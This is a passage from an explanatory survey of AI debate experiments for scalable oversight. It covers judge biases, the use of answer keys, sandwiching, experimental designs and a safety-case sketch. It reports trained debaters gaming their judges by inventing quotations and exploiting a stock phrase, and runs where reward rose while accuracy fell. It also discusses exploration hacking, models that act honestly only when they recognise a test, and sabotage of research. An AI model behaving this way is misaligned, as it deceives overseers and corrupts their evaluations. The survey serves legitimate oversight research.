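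Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%, higher than the participants' own, but the personas did not increase its agreement with them after debates, which was 66.1%.

This matters for training because a debater learns the weaknesses of the judge that rewards it. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to invent quotations and write in capital letters. People might see through those tricks but fall for others. AI judges and people seem to share some weaknesses, since the rewritten detective debates had first swayed AI judges and then people. But the study had no unscreened speeches for comparison, so we do not know how well the AI judges predicted what would sway people.

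An AI judge is good enough for testing whether training finds and exploits a judge's weaknesses, but it is a poor substitute for a human judge when measuring how much a person's false beliefs would help a liar. Experimenters have to give the AI those beliefs in a prompt, and it may abandon them more easily than a person would, or keep them only because it is following the prompt.

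## What does the experimenter gain by knowing the right answers?

Researchers who tested biased judges could tell which verdicts were wrong because they knew the right answers in advance, which the judges did not. Those answers can help honest answers win even if the judge never sees them, because experimenters use them to choose the questions, assign the debaters' sides, train the judge, adjust the rules and decide when to stop training. Developers supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer would have to do all of this without them.

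### Questions with one agreed answer

An experimenter who wants to count correct verdicts needs questions whose answers nobody disputes. QuALITY questions, for example, have answers that readers agree on when they have enough time. "Who sabotaged the ship?" would probably have such an answer, but "Was the mechanic right to do it?" might not, since two careful readers could disagree.

Questions that pass favor the honest debater, because the story contradicts the liar. If the question is whether the sabotage was justified, both debaters can stick to true statements, and the judge has to weigh them. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. Bowman and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had people question a language model about QuALITY stories. Participants found the model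 more useful for facts than for interpretation, and it was more likely to invent things when they asked about a story's message.

If nobody knew the answers, researchers could choose questions on which competent people agree after long study. But experts can make the same mistake, and this method would leave out disputed questions.

### Two options and an assigned liar

When the experimenter assigns one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, someone always argues for the right answer. The honest debater can also win just by refuting the other answer, because one of the two must be right. In the vacation example, by contrast, both options could be bad, so showing that Bali is a bad choice does not make Alaska a good one.

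Let *c* be the chance that either option is right, and *a* the judge's accuracy when one of them is. The judge then ends with a right answer in a share

*c* × *a*

of all debates. Experimenters who know the answers can set *c* to 100%. If two models had to come up with the options themselves and one of them was right only 70% of the time, a judge with the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured would end up with the right answer in 62% of debates.

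One replacement is to let the model choose its own answer and the judge reject it, as Elasky and colleagues did. Another is to let the judge leave a debate undecided. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman said he wants judges to settle a question only when one side has made a fully satisfactory case, even if many debates then end without a verdict.

A model that picks its own side, though, may never try to argue for a falsehood, whereas an experimenter who knows the answers can assign sides to make sure that somebody does. A researcher who had worked on debates with assigned sides commented that the format used by Elasky and colleagues "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case.

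### A judge that learned from the answer key

Known answers can also train the judge. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a report on experiments led by Ansh Radhakrishnan, is the clearest early example. The judge could not read the QuALITY stories, software marked the genuine quotations, and the debater and judge were both versions of the language model Claude 2. Training worked like this:

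1. The debater writes one argument for each of the two options, without seeing the opposing argument.
2. The judge reads both and gives option A a probability *p*.
3. The argument for A earns a reward of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the argument for B earns the negative of that. If *p* is 80%, the rewards are 1.39 and −1.39.
4. On some of the questions, the judge also learns to predict the right answer, which it gets from the answer key.

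The debater's reward did not depend on the answer key. A second, "blind" judge trained on the same answers but saw only the questions and the options. The table gives both judges' accuracy on 500 questions kept out of training.

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

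The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 points. Each figure combines debaters of different strengths, so the rise comes from the judge and not from a change in the debaters. The blind judge did not improve, which suggests that the other judge learned something about arguments and not just how right answers tend to be worded. The blind judge still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the options themselves contained a good deal of information about which answer was right.

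In an earlier version of the experiment, before the researchers began training the judge, the debater learned to open its case for a wrong answer by saying that the right one might seem correct "at first glance". The judge favored arguments that used this phrase. Once the judge trained alongside the debater, the trick stopped being a problem, probably because the answer key kept marking these arguments as wrong and the judge learned to distrust them. A judge that never learns which of its verdicts were mistaken lacks this protection. The critic in the Google DeepMind study could go on inventing quotations because its judge stayed fixed.

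The trained judge was also less affected by differences in the debaters' skill, though a stronger liar still lowered its accuracy considerably.

The usual plan for questions whose answers nobody knows is to train judges on questions people can check and hope the skill transfers. Bowman called transfer to harder and more unfamiliar subjects "a big open question". The Anthropic report proposes testing it by training the judge on several tasks, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new one. The 4.6 points are weak evidence of how well the skill would transfer, because the 500 test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. The debater could also find new tricks in a new subject, where there would be no answer key to correct the judge.

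Bowman expects careful people to stop falling for a fallacy if someone points it out often enough and they lose a few times. That is plausible for errors that show up on questions whose answers can be checked. But if judges make some errors only on questions whose answers nobody knows, nobody will be able to point those errors out.

### Wrong labels and mastered tasks

Researchers call the recorded right answers in a dataset its labels, and good labels are hard to find. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report dropping at least seven datasets while preparing their experiments on code, logic and mathematics. Some datasets had labels that were often wrong, and the models had already mastered others.

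| Subject | Dropped for wrong labels | Dropped because models had mastered them | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | BigCodeBench, APPS | HumanEval+ | CodeContests+ |
| Mathematics | OMNI-Math | None named | OlymMATH-Hard, UCMO and, after correction, AnswerBench-IMO |
| Logic and grid puzzles | None named | ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, the first ARC-AGI | ARC-AGI-2 |

The two problems make each other worse. Suppose a model solves 960 of 1,000 mathematics problems, and the answer key is wrong for 5% of them. The key then marks 48 correct solutions as wrong, along with the 40 wrong ones, so more than half of the supposed errors are correct. A perfect judge would reject only the 40 wrong solutions and get a macro-F1 of about 80% instead of 100%. A critic that defended the 48 correct solutions would appear to be misleading the judge.

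Debates can help find such mistakes. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, the transcripts exposed tasks whose written instructions did not match the tests that decided whether a program was correct. The researchers used the transcripts to build a corrected version of the dataset. This worked because a person could compare the instructions with the tests. If the label is an expert's opinion, a critic's disagreement with it may not show which is wrong.

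A usable task must be hard enough that the model makes mistakes but easy enough that someone has a reliable answer. As models improve, fewer tasks meet both conditions. The remaining tasks tend to have an exact test of success, such as whether a program passes its tests, a grid matches in every square or a competition answer is the right number. On such tasks, an honest critic can often refute a wrong answer with one counterexample. There is no comparable check for designing an experiment or choosing a research direction. Elasky and colleagues say they do not know whether their results will carry over to such work.

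### Adjusting the rules

Researchers rarely get a debate format right at the first attempt, and they use labels to find out what went wrong. In one of their programming experiments, Elasky and colleagues instructed the judge to be sceptical of the proposer and to work through an example before deciding. They looked at solutions that both debaters had accepted and the judge had then rejected, and found that the judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes.

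Removing four passages from the instructions barely changed debate's macro-F1 (83.3% to 84.7%) but raised consultancy's from 69.2% to 77.4%. Those passages had made the judge worse at assessing a proposer who argued alone, which accounted for about half of debate's original advantage. Without labels, the researchers could not have known which instructions were better or that the original comparison had favoured debate.

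Picking the format with the highest score also tends to overstate its accuracy, because the score is partly luck. Suppose eight formats each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on a different set of 128 questions. The highest score will be about 76% on average. Testing the chosen format on fresh questions removes this error, but those questions need labels too. A format may also suit the kind of question used to choose it and work less well on others.

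Experimenters can spot some faults without knowing the right answers. The DeepMind researchers could have counted words to see that unrestricted critiques were growing longer. But they needed the right answers to confirm that a 150-word limit kept the proposer accurate. It is also hard to choose when to stop training without them. Developers who lack the right answers could instead use a similar task with known answers to fix the rules and the length of training in advance.

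### Measuring a method and building it

The argument for labelled tasks is that without them nobody can tell whether a method worked. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, reward rose while accuracy fell, and anyone who saw only the reward would have called the runs a success. An experiment on questions without known answers might be more realistic, but it could not have revealed the fall in accuracy.

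The defence justifies using labels to measure a result, but not to build the method, because developers will not have labels for the questions that matter. In their main runs, Kenton and colleagues kept the right answers out of training and used them only to calculate accuracy. They point out that developers who had such labels for a real task would simply train on them. The judge in the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, learned directly from labels, so the method depended on them.

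Over a series of experiments, a researcher may use the right answers only to score each run, then change the rules after seeing the score. The final rules then depend on the answers even though no model has trained on them. We therefore need to know how many versions the researchers tried and whether they tested the final one on a task they hadn't used to choose it.

### Sandwiching

One experimental design keeps the right answers from the supervisors. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. In her example, GPT-3, a language model, had been trained on more text about illness than most people have read, but its medical advice was often no better than a random internet user's. People without medical training would try to get good advice out of such a model, and doctors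 would judge the result. A reader suggested keeping the experts and their data out of the training process entirely, and Cotra agreed.

Sandwiching also doesn't require tasks with clear-cut answers. Cotra wanted to study tasks that have no simple automatic measure of success, unlike the board game Go, where a program can always determine who won. A doctor can grade a page of medical advice even though no answer key exists.

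Bowman and colleagues divide the work into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied, and the experts grade the outcome only afterwards. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the method and start again. They want a method that lets non-experts succeed at the first attempt, without grades to guide them.

Their own experiment was a simpler version that used existing labels instead of experts. People could question a language model freely while they answered multiple-choice questions. One group worked on exam questions in specialised subjects, and the other had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the whole story.

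| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either did alone, but the participants saw the right answer after every question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removed a major difficulty, because people supervising an advanced system would have to decide for themselves when their method was reliable enough. The feedback seems to have had little direct effect on scores, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

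The researchers also left out one of the five participants in each group. Working alone, these two people had scored 84% and 89%, better than the model, so they did not count as less capable supervisors. This fit the design, but the researchers needed the labels to identify them. They note that leaving these participants out also made it harder to observe cases in which the model's help was useless.

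The labels also showed that the four-person vote was overconfident. When its confidence reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the reading questions. The participants could discover this only from the answers the researchers showed them.

Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the supervisors and who agree on what a good answer is. One reader of Cotra's post observed that people disagree little about the standards for medical advice, but much more about what an AI system should value. Even where standards are clear, suitable experts can be hard to find. Bowman's talk describes the science questions in GPQA, which a specialist in the same field can answer but a scientist from another field usually cannot, even after searching online for half an hour or more.

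Once a model surpasses the best specialists, nobody can grade it. Cotra replies that a method may deserve some trust by then if it has worked in several subjects and for supervisors of different abilities, and has never used the experts' knowledge. She sees no particular reason for it to fail just as the model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. This argument is reasonable for a small improvement but weaker for a large one, because a much more capable model could produce longer and harder arguments than any earlier test included.

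## How could experiments take these advantages away?

Sandwiching withholds the right answers from the supervisors, but the experiment can still use clumsy liars, short arguments and unbiased judges. To find out how much one of these advantages inflates the result, researchers have to remove it and keep everything else the same.

### Stronger lies

Researchers can strengthen a weak liar by training it against the judge, or by having it write many drafts and keeping the one the judge finds most convincing. They should leave the honest debater unchanged, or they will measure the effect of improving both sides. They can raise the liar's skill in steps by increasing the number of drafts, for instance from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. If judge accuracy hardly falls, weak lies probably weren't inflating the result much. If accuracy is still falling at 64 drafts, a more skilful liar would lower it further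 than the experiment shows.

The main confound is luck, because a judge whose verdicts vary will sometimes rate a poor argument highly, and choosing the highest-scoring of 64 drafts makes it more likely that such an argument is picked. The researchers should therefore choose the draft with one set of verdicts and measure accuracy with another. The search can also be expensive. Arcadia Alignment, which searched for good moves on both sides, needed about 52,500 calls to the debating model for each question, at a cost of about $500.

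Even a long search may miss the best lies. The safety-case sketch that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in 2025 proposes a test for a related problem called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. The test keeps one debater fixed and trains its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that it had not been avoiding better strategies. Researchers could likewise train a liar further against a fixed honest debater. If the liar's reward keeps rising, the earlier search had not found its best lies.

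### Fact checks and planted flaws

Researchers can measure how much checkable evidence helps by running the same debates with zero, one, two, five, twenty and unlimited fact checks. They need to test several numbers because a few checks can do harm, as they did in the experiment with imaginary continents. They should also vary who picks the claim to check. If checks help only when software picks the claim that the answer depends on, the judge may be benefiting from the hint about which claim matters. This is the main confound, and researchers can test for it by checking randomly chosen claims, which would give no such hint.

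To test the effect of argument length, researchers need tasks they can extend at will. They could write arguments of 8, 64 or 512 steps, each with one false step. The honest debater must find it hard to locate that step, as in the obfuscated arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to prevent, or the experiment will test only patience. Researchers could make this hard by telling the honest debater the true total of a list of figures but letting it look up only a few of them.

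A longer argument is also harder for the judge to read, which could lower accuracy even if the honest debater could easily find the flaw. To separate the two effects, researchers can tell the honest debater where the flaw is in some of the long debates. If accuracy recovers, the loss came from the difficulty of finding the flaw. The limit on look-ups is still artificial, because a real debater might find another way to show that the argument fails.

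### Planted biases and locked answers

When researchers choose the judge's bias, they know which verdicts it should affect. They can select people who hold a particular false belief, as Carro and colleagues did, or train an AI judge to trust a certain kind of claim. Comparing the same judge with and without the bias shows how much the judge's neutrality was helping honesty.

The main confound is that a planted bias may be easier or harder to correct than a natural one. A debate may also change one verdict without changing the belief behind it. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking some people to judge a different claim on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0), so it is unclear whether the correction carried over to the second claim.

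Testing several biases separately takes many judges. Liu and colleagues planned for about 80 people to judge each of their four styles of manipulation, which is enough to reliably detect a shift of about 16 percentage points. They would have needed roughly 265 people for each style to detect a shift of 8.6 points, the size they found overall.

To remove the advantage of known answers, someone outside the team can withhold the answers until the team has fixed its method. To prove that each plan came first, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) locked the written plan for each stage with a hash before running that stage. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The lock prevents undetected changes within a stage, but a later stage can still depend on the results of an earlier one.

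To measure how much access to the answers helps, some teams could develop debate rules with the answers and others without, and an outsider could then score every finished method once on new questions. Because teams differ in skill, the comparison needs several teams of each kind. Teams without access might still benefit from known answers indirectly, by copying rules from published studies, such as the 150-word limit on critiques, that researchers had used known answers to check.

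### One experiment with 16 conditions

Researchers could vary four of these features together. Suppose an invented port may import at most 10,000 tonnes of grain a year. A proposer lists last year's shipments and concludes that the port kept to the limit. In half the debates, the list is correct. In the other half, the list understates one shipment and the true total is over the limit. A critic argues that the list contains an error. The critic knows the true total, so it knows whether the list is correct, but it can look up the records of only four shipments. The judge reads the list and the arguments and decides whether the list is correct.

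The proposer lies when the list is false, and the critic lies when it is true. A judge who accepted every list, or rejected every list, would be right half the time.

| Feature | With the advantage | Without the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | Follows a prompt to lie | Trained to win before this judge |
| Evidence | Software marks genuine records | No marks, so a debater can forge a record |
| Length | 8 shipments | 64 shipments |
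| Judge | No planted bias | Trained to trust any argument that mentions an auditor |

Four features with two versions each give 16 conditions. The honest debater stays the same in all of them, but the liar needs separate training for each combination of the other three features, because training with only a neutral judge gives it no reason to mention an auditor. An outsider keeps the answers until the rules are final. An honest critic who looks up four shipments at random finds the false one half the time in a list of 8, but only 6% of the time in a list of 64.

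The researchers estimate how much each advantage inflates accuracy by subtracting the average accuracy in the eight conditions without it from the average in the eight with it. Every debate contributes to all four estimates, so this design needs far fewer debates than four separate experiments. Measuring accuracy relative to an unaided judge, who sees neither the list nor the debate, would not change the estimates, because that judge would score about 50% in every condition. Using consultancy as the baseline would, because a consultant can mention an auditor too.

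### How many debates this would take

Suppose accuracy is about 80% and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If *p* is the accuracy and *d* the difference, the number of debates on each side of the comparison is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

= 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0025

≈ 1,000.

Each side of the comparison has eight conditions, so 128 debates per condition gives 1,024 debates per side and 2,048 in total. Liu and colleagues paid people $4.50 to judge one debate, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. At those rates, judging all 2,048 debates would cost about $10,000.

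Testing four features at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if none of them has an effect. A strict correction raises the number of debates needed to about 1,430 a side, or 179 in each condition.

The calculation also assumes that the verdicts are independent. Repeated votes by the same AI judge are not. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly the errors in such votes correlate on one test, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. If *k* votes have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

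*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Eight votes with these correlations are worth between 1.0 and 1.4. The researchers therefore need 128 different debates in each condition, and preferably many different lists, instead of a few debates judged many times.

### Why the combinations matter

Removing one advantage at a time could make both seem unimportant, because the harm may depend on removing them together. A skilled liar can't mislead a perfect judge, and a judge's bias may do little harm if the liar never finds it. The invented results below, averaged over the other two features, show how this could happen.

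| | Neutral judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted liar | 86% | 85% |
| Trained liar | 83% | 66% |

Starting from the top left, training the liar costs 3 points and biasing the judge costs 1. Adding these gives an expected loss of 4 points, but making both changes costs 20. The other 16 points are the interaction, which is the difference between what training the liar costs before a biased judge and before a neutral one:

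(85 − 66) − (86 − 83) = 16.

Kenton and colleagues saw a different interaction in their 2026 training runs. Adding a rebuttal helped a weakened judge but brought no further gain with the standard judge.

Interactions take more debates to detect because they compare four smaller groups. With 2,048 debates, each cell of the table above contains 512, enough to reliably detect an interaction of about 10 points. A 5-point interaction would need about 8,000 debates, or 500 in each condition. Detecting 5 points of inflation in debate's lead over consultancy would also take about 8,000 sessions, half of them consultancies, because that is also a difference between two differences.

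Sixteen conditions still cover only two versions of each feature. If the evidence feature were the number of fact checks, comparing zero checks with twenty would miss any harm caused by two checks. A smaller experiment that tests more versions of a feature should come first.

### Scoring how well a method rewards honesty

Comparing debate fairly with other methods also requires a measure that works for all of them. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a method in which an AI chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate on them without supervising anything.

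Their alternative is the agent score difference,

ASD = log *p*ₜ − log *p*𝒻.

Here *p*ₜ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI argues for it, and *p*𝒻 is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that instead, in a separate run. If *p*ₜ is 0.8 and *p*𝒻 is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, so the AI earns more reward by telling the truth. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

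In a small demonstration, Claude and DeepSeek models debated 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In some versions, the debaters had a calculator and the judge did not, so the gap between them came from access to a tool rather than a hidden text. The scores below use squared errors because logarithmic scores can become infinite.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
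| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but by less than the comparison with consultancy suggests. For a judge alone, or a debate in which both sides speak at the same time, the score equals 4*p* − 2, where *p* is the average probability the judge assigns to the right answer. The judge alone therefore assigned the right answer a probability of about 81% on average, and debate raised this to about 85%.

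The calculator probably did little to widen the gap. The researchers had a model write the false answers and told it to prefer conceptual errors, because debaters with calculators would rarely make arithmetic mistakes. The judge had to understand the problem to spot a conceptual error, and a calculator would not have helped much. The researchers suggest web search, code execution and formal proof checking as tools for harder tasks. These could give debaters evidence that the judge cannot reproduce.

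The measure removes the need to assume how often an AI will choose to lie, but it does not make the lies any better. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how well current models can imitate a dishonest system when told to. They propose looking at the worst scores as well as the average, because a method that rewards honesty on most questions could still reward a rare and very harmful lie.

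### Choosing tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard

A good measure is informative only if debate can improve performance on the task. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect debate to have an advantage over ordinary human feedback on tasks with many complex possible answers, which AI systems can explore part by part. Ordinary feedback will do well enough if the task is too simple, and training with debate will never get started if the task is too complex for current models.

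They also see drawbacks in the two usual ways of creating a gap between debater and judge. An information gap leaves out future systems' advantages in reasoning and persuasion, and a weaker AI judge may be so bad at following arguments that its verdicts are mostly noise.

Researchers could use a pilot study with known answers to find a suitable task. The judge alone should do clearly worse than an expert, because otherwise debate cannot improve the result. The debaters should usually know the right answer. The judge should also do better after reading an expert's sound critique, because if that does not help, a debater's arguments probably will not either. Choosing a task this way favours debate, so the results apply only to tasks that meet these conditions.

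### Is success on easy tasks necessary?

Arcadia Alignment began with tasks whose answers a program can check, reasoning that "if debate training can't deliver uplift here, it almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones." The argument is that harder tasks keep the difficulties of easy ones and add more, such as vague standards and evidence that nobody can verify. Success on easy tasks would then be necessary but not sufficient for debate to work on harder ones.

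Success on a toy task is not enough to show that debate will work with more advanced systems, because easy tasks leave too much out. It is less certain that success is necessary, since debate can fail on a toy task for reasons that would not apply to a more advanced system. For example, debates about reading passages failed to help judges in 2022, but a year later debate did help judges with the same kind of story.

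One cause of such failures is a weak honest debater. Arcadia Alignment switched off its debaters' private reasoning to save money, so the critic had to look for errors while writing to the judge. It often announced several that it then realised were not errors. By the time it found a real one, the judge had reason to distrust it. A critic that could reason privately first might have won the same debate.

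When an honest debater fails, the judge may be at fault instead. Kenton and colleagues suspected this when their critic was slow to learn how to convince the judge of correct verdicts. An honest debater can't succeed if the judge doesn't respond to good arguments, and a future human judge might respond better.

How much a failure should count against a method depends on how often failures are artefacts of the experiment. Suppose half of all proposed methods would work on hard tasks, and that 90% of these pass the toy test, along with 60% of the rest. A pass then raises the probability that a method works on hard tasks from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. Now suppose weak debaters cause half of the methods that would otherwise have passed to fail. A failure then lowers the probability only to 44%, while a pass still raises it to 60%.

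When a debate fails, researchers can find out why by replacing one part at a time. If an expert's rebuttal leads the judge to the right verdict, the honest debater was too weak. If the judge rejects that rebuttal but a stronger judge accepts it, the first judge was too weak. If the debate still fails with both the expert and the stronger judge, that is much better evidence against debate itself. But if the judge was already right on nearly every question without help, a lack of improvement means only that the task was too easy.

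### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system can be used safely for a given purpose. UK AISI's sketch of a safety case concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The sketch sets out four claims that developers would need to defend to show that the system will not sabotage the research.

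| Claim | Evidence required | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has made the system play the debate game about as well as possible | Signs that training has settled, and proof that the system has not avoided better strategies | Nobody knows how to obtain that proof |
| A system that plays this well is almost always right | Proof that the rules lead to the truth, and trial debates that measure judges' systematic errors | Trials with known answers may not apply to other questions |
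| It stays that way in use | Continued training on the system's actual work | Not enough where a few mistakes could be disastrous |
| The remaining mistakes cannot add up to great harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The system might spread subtle sabotage over a long time |

The 16-condition experiment would mainly provide evidence for the second claim, by measuring how often judges go wrong and why. It would reveal little about whether a model had avoided certain strategies in training, or whether its mistakes could add up to sabotage.

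The claims also require much lower error rates than toy experiments usually achieve. A system that takes 1,000 actions and is wrong 1% of the time makes about 10 mistakes, and the sketch assumes that each could be as harmful as possible. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, researchers would need the system to answer about 300 representative questions without an error. Policy accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' debate runs peaked at 74.7%. Most of those errors were presumably failures at difficult mathematics rather than lies, but they still count because the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers.

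UK AISI does not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify systems that already exist, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. By that standard, developers should run experiments like these while they can still change the system's training, and repeat them as the system changes.

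### Disanalogies that remain

Even the best version of these experiments would differ from the intended use in some ways. Current models know more than most judges about many subjects, but researchers can score a debate only if an expert, a program or a later observation can settle the question. Shah and colleagues also point out that nobody knows what the gap between people and superhuman systems will look like, so researchers cannot check how well they have imitated it.

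Planted faults differ from natural ones because the experimenter knows about them. Researchers can use them to measure what happens when a judge trusts auditors too much, but they cannot plant an error that everyone makes and nobody has noticed. If all the experts share such an error, the answer key will contain it too.

Researchers can make a debater lie through prompting or special training, but they can't learn from this what a system would do if it had developed its own reasons to deceive and recognised the experiment as a test. Such a system might argue honestly in every condition, and the researchers would conclude that it was bad at deceiving or that the judge was good at catching lies.

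An honest system may also reach a correct answer that it cannot explain. Shah and colleagues note that a model can learn statistical patterns, or concepts that no short description captures, and act on them correctly. Researchers could study this now with questions whose answers are known, so that they can confirm the model is right. Without known answers, a judge could not tell whether a model lacks a good argument because it cannot explain a correct answer or because its answer is wrong.
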